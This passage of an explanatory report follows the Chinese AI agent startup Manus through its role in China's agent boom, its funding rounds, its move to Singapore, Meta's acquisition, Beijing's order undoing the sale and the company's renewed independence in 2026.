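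ByteDance and Alibaba made much the same move within a month. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* links the change to the billions of yuan the big companies had spent attracting consumers. Tencent was already in the same market with WorkBuddy, whose desktop version had more than 20 million visits in June 2026.

### Did Manus start the boom?

Two days after the launch, TechNode wrote that Manus might be the first product to signal the start of China's agent era. OODA Loop's *Manus has kick-started an AI agent boom in China*, an excerpt from a June 2025 MIT Technology Review article, noted that many of the country's new general agents had appeared in the previous two months, after Manus.

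The dates don't support the strongest version of this claim. AutoGLM could already order coffee in October 2024. Caixin's *AI Agents Trigger the Next Tech Battlefield in China* (2025) traces the race among big technology companies back to early 2024, and its companion article in Caixin Weekly lists Zhipu, Honor and Lenovo among the companies with agent products. ByteDance's Coze team turned from chatbots to automating work in the second half of 2023, and Baidu announced Miaoda in November 2024. Alibaba relaunched Quark about a week after Manus appeared, too soon for a large company to have planned and built the new version in response.

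In 36Kr, Zhou credits both Claude and Manus with setting off the boom, which is a better explanation. An earlier wave of agent startups had appeared in 2023, but one investor told 36Kr that those companies were struggling by 2024 and that most had gone back to customized software for repeating fixed office routines. The idea was much the same in both waves, but the models had improved. Anthropic introduced a common standard for connecting models to tools in November 2024, then released a model that was better at programming in February 2025. Without these advances, Manus would probably have been another disappointing agent.

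There is direct evidence, though, that Manus influenced startups. LiblibAI, a Chinese company known for AI images, had long wanted to build an agent for designers but couldn't settle on a format until it saw Manus. "We started aggressively building three days after Manus launched," a person close to the company told 36Kr. LiblibAI built its agent, Lovart, in less than two months. Lovart and others also adopted the Manus layout, with a conversation on one side and a view of the agent's work on the other.

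It also brought a lot of attention. Similarweb estimated that the Manus site had 23.76 million visits in March 2025, when hardly anyone had an invitation code, so most of the visitors must have been merely curious. The English version of Zhou's article also says that Manus had 23 million monthly active users in its first month, which looks like the same figure with visits mistaken for users. The fall to 17.30 million visits in June is weak evidence that people were giving up on the product, since many of the March visitors had never been able to use it.

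Some startups turned the interest into revenue quickly. A flyer at a San Francisco summit in June 2025 advertised that Genspark, an agent from a company founded by a former Baidu executive, had reached $36 million in annual recurring revenue within 45 days. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, so the figure means about $3 million a month, which would add up to $36 million over a year only if subscribers stayed.

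Manus probably brought the startup boom forward by some months and gave it a recognizable form. The large companies would most likely have released agents in 2025 without it, because they already had the projects and the models were ready. Copying Manus early did not guarantee success. By the time of Zhou's article, Lovart was the only Manus-inspired product that had kept up real momentum, and an investor expected the others to retreat into specialized work.

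## Why did Manus leave China, and what became of it?

Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the first half of 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December. The Chinese government then ordered the two companies to undo the sale, and Manus has been independent again since September 2026. Who owned the company mattered in most of these events.

### The money before the move

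The company's first backers were Chinese. ZhenFund led a small round in 2023, and Tencent and HongShan invested in November 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) puts the Tencent and HongShan round at about $10 million. Its figures imply that the company was then worth about $100 million.

ByteDance reportedly offered about $30 million for the company in 2024, and Xiao Hong turned it down. Later accounts credit this story to 36Kr, citing an article on its English site dated 30 December 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Spent Billions in Anger: Why Didn't a Chinese Company Buy Manus?* 36Kr republished the article from Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), part of a Chinese news portal. Leiphone, another Chinese technology site, had reported the offer before either of them.

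36Kr only republished the story and Phoenix Tech may have relied on Leiphone, so the three outlets don't provide three separate confirmations. The offer itself is plausible, since Manus did not exist for most of 2024 and ByteDance would have been buying a browser assistant and a good team.

In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark, an early backer of Uber and Snap, led a $75 million round that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the round's investors received about 15% of the company. Manus had been out for less than two months and had just begun charging users $39 or $199 a month.

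### The Treasury's review

In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the US Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment. American rules in force since 2 January 2025 require investors to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and forbid others. For general-purpose AI, the main test is how much computation went into training the system. Investors must report a deal if training took more than 10^23 operations, and can't make the deal if it took more than 10^25.

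Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules didn't apply because Manus did not train its own foundation models and Butterfly Effect's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands.

The point about training is good because, although Butterfly Effect had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. The company's best legal defense in Washington was that Manus was a wrapper, a label Chinese critics were using as an insult.

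The Cayman registration was a weaker argument, because it also matters under the rules where a company has its headquarters and does most of its business, which in April 2025 was still China. Moving the headquarters would make the argument much stronger, at least for any later American investment. After the company moved, the review largely faded as a concern in Washington.

### The move to Singapore

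Osawa's article for The Information, *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*, reports that the company's leaders discussed a headquarters outside China after the Benchmark deal. They already had a Singapore company, registered in August 2023. The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, which also relies on The Information, reports that the three founders themselves moved in May 2025. Zhang Tao confirmed in June that the headquarters had moved.

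The layoffs became public on 8 July. Zhang (2025), in *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*, reported for the business site TMTPost that the company had about 120 staff in China and had transferred more than 40 core technical employees. Other accounts count those 40 among the 120, which would mean about 80 people lost their jobs. The company offered them severance of between "N+3" and "2N", where N is a month's pay for each year worked. For an employee of three years, nearly as long as the company had existed, both formulas give six months' pay.

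According to TechNode, Butterfly Effect told The Paper that it had adjusted some teams to improve operational efficiency. Companies usually say this about layoffs, and it doesn't explain why the jobs had to leave China.

36Kr also covered the departure. TechNode's *Manus explains China exit and global shift highlights open source agent approach* (2025) credits 36Kr as its source. Like the credit for the ByteDance offer, this one doesn't show whether 36Kr's staff wrote the article or 36Kr republished it.

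Plans for a Chinese version of Manus also fell through. In March the company had announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team to build Manus's functions on Qwen's open models, which would have let it serve Chinese users without Claude. By July it had deleted the announcement and cleared its Chinese social media accounts. A former employee told a Chinese news site that the collaboration would not go ahead, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). The company's website still described the Chinese product as "under development".

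### Why it probably left

Reporters and analysts offered several explanations, and some are much better than others.

Access to advanced chips is one of the least convincing explanations for Manus's departure. Zhang's TMTPost article cites a source close to the company who blamed a shortage of Nvidia chips for slowing its work. Lin, in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, also calls chips a major factor and points to the American export controls of April 2025. But Washington had already restricted two of the chips Lin lists, the A100 and H100, in 2022. More importantly, Butterfly Effect pays for the output of Claude, which Anthropic runs on its suppliers' hardware, so Butterfly Effect needed advanced chips mainly for its fine-tuned Qwen models.

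Access to models mattered more. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, told TMTPost that a headquarters in China limits a company's ability to work with OpenAI, Gemini or Claude. This was still only a risk for Manus, which had launched from China using Claude. The risk grew in September 2025, when Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China. Because the rule is based on ownership, moving the headquarters would not be enough to satisfy it.

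The team didn't necessarily have to leave China to sell abroad, since it had sold Monica to foreign customers from there for about two years. But Manus was more conspicuous, and American business customers might worry about giving files and passwords to a Chinese agent. The founders had turned down investment from Chinese local governments partly because of this concern.

By the time Manus abandoned its Chinese version, ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba all had agents and could afford to give them away. This domestic competition explains the decision well, but not why engineers working on the foreign product had to leave Beijing.

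The American investment best fits the timing of the move. The leaders discussed moving after Benchmark invested, and the founders left the same month the Treasury's review became public. A company worried only about customers could have opened a sales office in Singapore and kept its cheaper engineers in China. Closing almost the whole Chinese operation makes more sense if Manus wanted American regulators and investors to stop seeing it as a Chinese company.

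### The sale to Meta

The company grew quickly after the move. Its total revenue was running at about $90 million a year in August 2025 and $125 million in December. On 17 December it announced that annual recurring revenue, which counts only subscriptions, had passed $100 million. It was looking for new investment at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached.

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December without giving a price. Caixin's *Chinese Startup Manus Swept Up in Global M&A Frenzy for AI* (2026) puts the price at $2 billion to $3 billion and describes a hurried negotiation in Singapore, about a month after Meta's first contact. Manus would keep selling its service from Singapore and end its remaining operations in China. At $2 billion, the 15% stake that investors bought in the April round would have been worth $300 million, four times what they paid.

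That week 36Kr republished articles on why no Chinese company had bought Manus and on why Manus had left China. The founders had moved seven months before the sale, and Tencent and HongShan were shareholders throughout, so a lack of interest in China can't be the answer to both questions.

The Phoenix Tech article's headline also understates how interested Chinese companies had been, since the article itself describes ByteDance's offer. By December the obstacles were different. Caixin reported that the Chinese internet giants showed little interest because Manus's products were for overseas markets. American buyers were scarce too, since Google was building something similar, OpenAI was busy with its restructuring, and xAI would not pay a premium. The question "Why didn't a Chinese company buy Manus?" is therefore slightly misleading, because hardly anyone except Meta was willing to pay $2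 billion for it.

### Beijing orders the sale undone

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced it would check whether the sale complied with the country's rules on exports and technology transfer. The review looked legally awkward because, according to Caixin, Manus had no operations or intellectual property in China at the time of the sale, and a source said the deal had already closed.

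The government also applied pressure by barring Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China while officials examined the deal. Registering a company in Singapore doesn't prevent this when its founders are Chinese citizens in China.

On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law". *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) explained that the order was hard to carry out because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors including Tencent and HongShan had received their money.

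Gordon doubted that Manus was especially strategic and thought Beijing was reacting to the company's obvious "Singapore-washing", its attempt to shed its Chinese identity by moving. Chinese state media had a similar phrase, 洗澡式出海, roughly "taking a bath on the way overseas". This explanation is persuasive because Manus depended largely on American models and Ji had published much of its design, so there was little secret technology left to protect. But if the government had let the sale stand, other Chinese AI companies could have followed the same route.

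Meta began separating the businesses in June. It cut Manus's staff off from Meta's internal data and stopped Meta employees from using Manus on internal projects, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. An internal memo said that Meta was "sunsetting" Manus, which meant ending its use inside Meta, not shutting down the product. Meanwhile, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

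Chinese investors, including Tencent and HongShan, raised money and bought Manus's shares from Meta, a person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元* (2026). Some of them had sold the company only months before. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside investor, according to 凤凰网科技's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026). The person close to the deal called the result a win for everyone, which is generous. The buyback price has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta recovered all its money.

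Manus told users on 11 August that it would become independent again, and it did so on 1 September under its three original founders.

### The October 2026 round

On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund also took part. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) noted that the announcement gave neither a valuation nor a purpose for the money. The widely repeated $4 billion valuation comes from earlier Bloomberg reporting, which cited unnamed sources. Lianhe Zaobao says that this valuation includes the new investment, and that all $500 million was new money, separate from the buyback.

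| Date | Buyer or investors | Reported value | Yearly revenue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ByteDance (offer declined) | $30 million | Not reported |
| November 2024 | Tencent, HongShan | About $100 million | Not reported |
| April 2025 | Benchmark and others | About $500 million | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Meta | $2 billion to $3 billion | Just over $100 million |
| October 2026 | Boyu, IDG and others | About $4 billion | $400 million to $500 million (June) |

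The latest revenue figure comes from press reports, not published accounts. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters story, cites The Information for about $500 million, while 凤凰网科技 gives a range of $400 million to $500 million. The sum in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars.

The company's value rose more slowly than its revenue. Meta paid at least 20 times annual recurring revenue, while the October investors paid eight to ten times. Radar Finance (2026), in *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”*, also noted the lower multiple. Multiples normally fall as a company grows, but investors also had reasons for caution, including a crowded market and the likelihood that Beijing would block another American buyer.

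### Which December judgements survived

The idea that a startup could leave China and then sell to an American giant lasted less than four months. When Meta bought Manus, some commentators thought Chinese founders could now "dream bigger" than a sale to ByteDance or Tencent, as Caixin put it. After the April order, Gordon expected founders to consider starting abroad, because moving later had attracted the scrutiny it was supposed to avoid.

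The judgement that Chinese companies weren't interested was only partly right. None has bought Manus outright, but Tencent increased its investment after Manus's revenue had grown four- or fivefold and Meta had to sell the company.

Opinions on the benefits of Meta's ownership are harder to judge. Gao Ning, who co-founded a community for Chinese AI entrepreneurs, thought that access to Meta's 3.5 billion daily users would give Manus something it couldn't build alone for years. Luan Xiaofan, an executive at the database company Zilliz, doubted the fit and pointed to Meta's changing priorities. Manus's revenue rose steeply in the first half of 2026, while Meta owned it, but no published figures show how much of the growth came through Meta. The government ended Meta's ownership before either of them could be proved right. Meta then put more effort into its own agent, Muse, according to *AI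 agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), so it now competes with Manus.

The earlier worry about Manus's suppliers has held up best. 嗅态 (2026), in *Manus的生存悖论*, a WeChat essay republished by the business site Huxiu, argues that Manus pays its future rivals more with every task it sells. According to the essay, Manus processed over 147 trillion tokens in its first eight months. At Claude Sonnet's early-2025 prices, that many tokens would cost about $440 million as input without caching, or $44 million if every token came from the cache. The revenue rates reported for August and December suggest that Manus took in very roughly $50 million in that period. Manus must therefore have relied heavily on cheaper models or negotiated discounts, unless it was losing a great deal of money.

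New owners could make this problem worse. Lianhe Zaobao's source said Chinese capital now dominates the shareholding. If Anthropic still enforces its 2025 ownership rule, and firms based in China hold more than half of Butterfly Effect, Manus could lose access to Claude altogether. One response is to own something that a change of model doesn't affect. 嗅态 sees Cue, a personal assistant launched with Manus 2.0 on 28 September, as an example. Cue gives an agent its own email address and digital wallet, and builds up a record of the user's messages, payments and tasks.

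The company's retreat from China has turned out to be partial and temporary. 可杨 (2026) reported in *Manus更新版本，发布智能助手Cue，并招募团队着手面向国内市场开发产品* that it is working with Chinese model makers on a product for the domestic market. All 17 jobs that it advertised on the day of the October announcement were in Beijing. This renewed hiring, now that Benchmark and Meta are gone, supports the view that American capital was behind the closure of the Chinese team. Yet version 2.0 is for foreign users, and the company still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore because it wants a base near its foreign customers.

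The authorities have lifted the travel bans on Xiao and Ji, and Xiao has since traveled between China and Singapore. A Hong Kong listing is possible, but a source told Reuters that the company won't begin the process before 2027. Jiemian News reported that Xiao registered another company in Beijing on 30 November 2026, 北京蝴蝶新生科技 (roughly "Butterfly Rebirth Technology"). Xiao owns all of it, and its registered capital is 1,000 yuan, or about $150. The registration covers AI software development, which would suit the planned Chinese product, but Xiao has not publicly linked the two.
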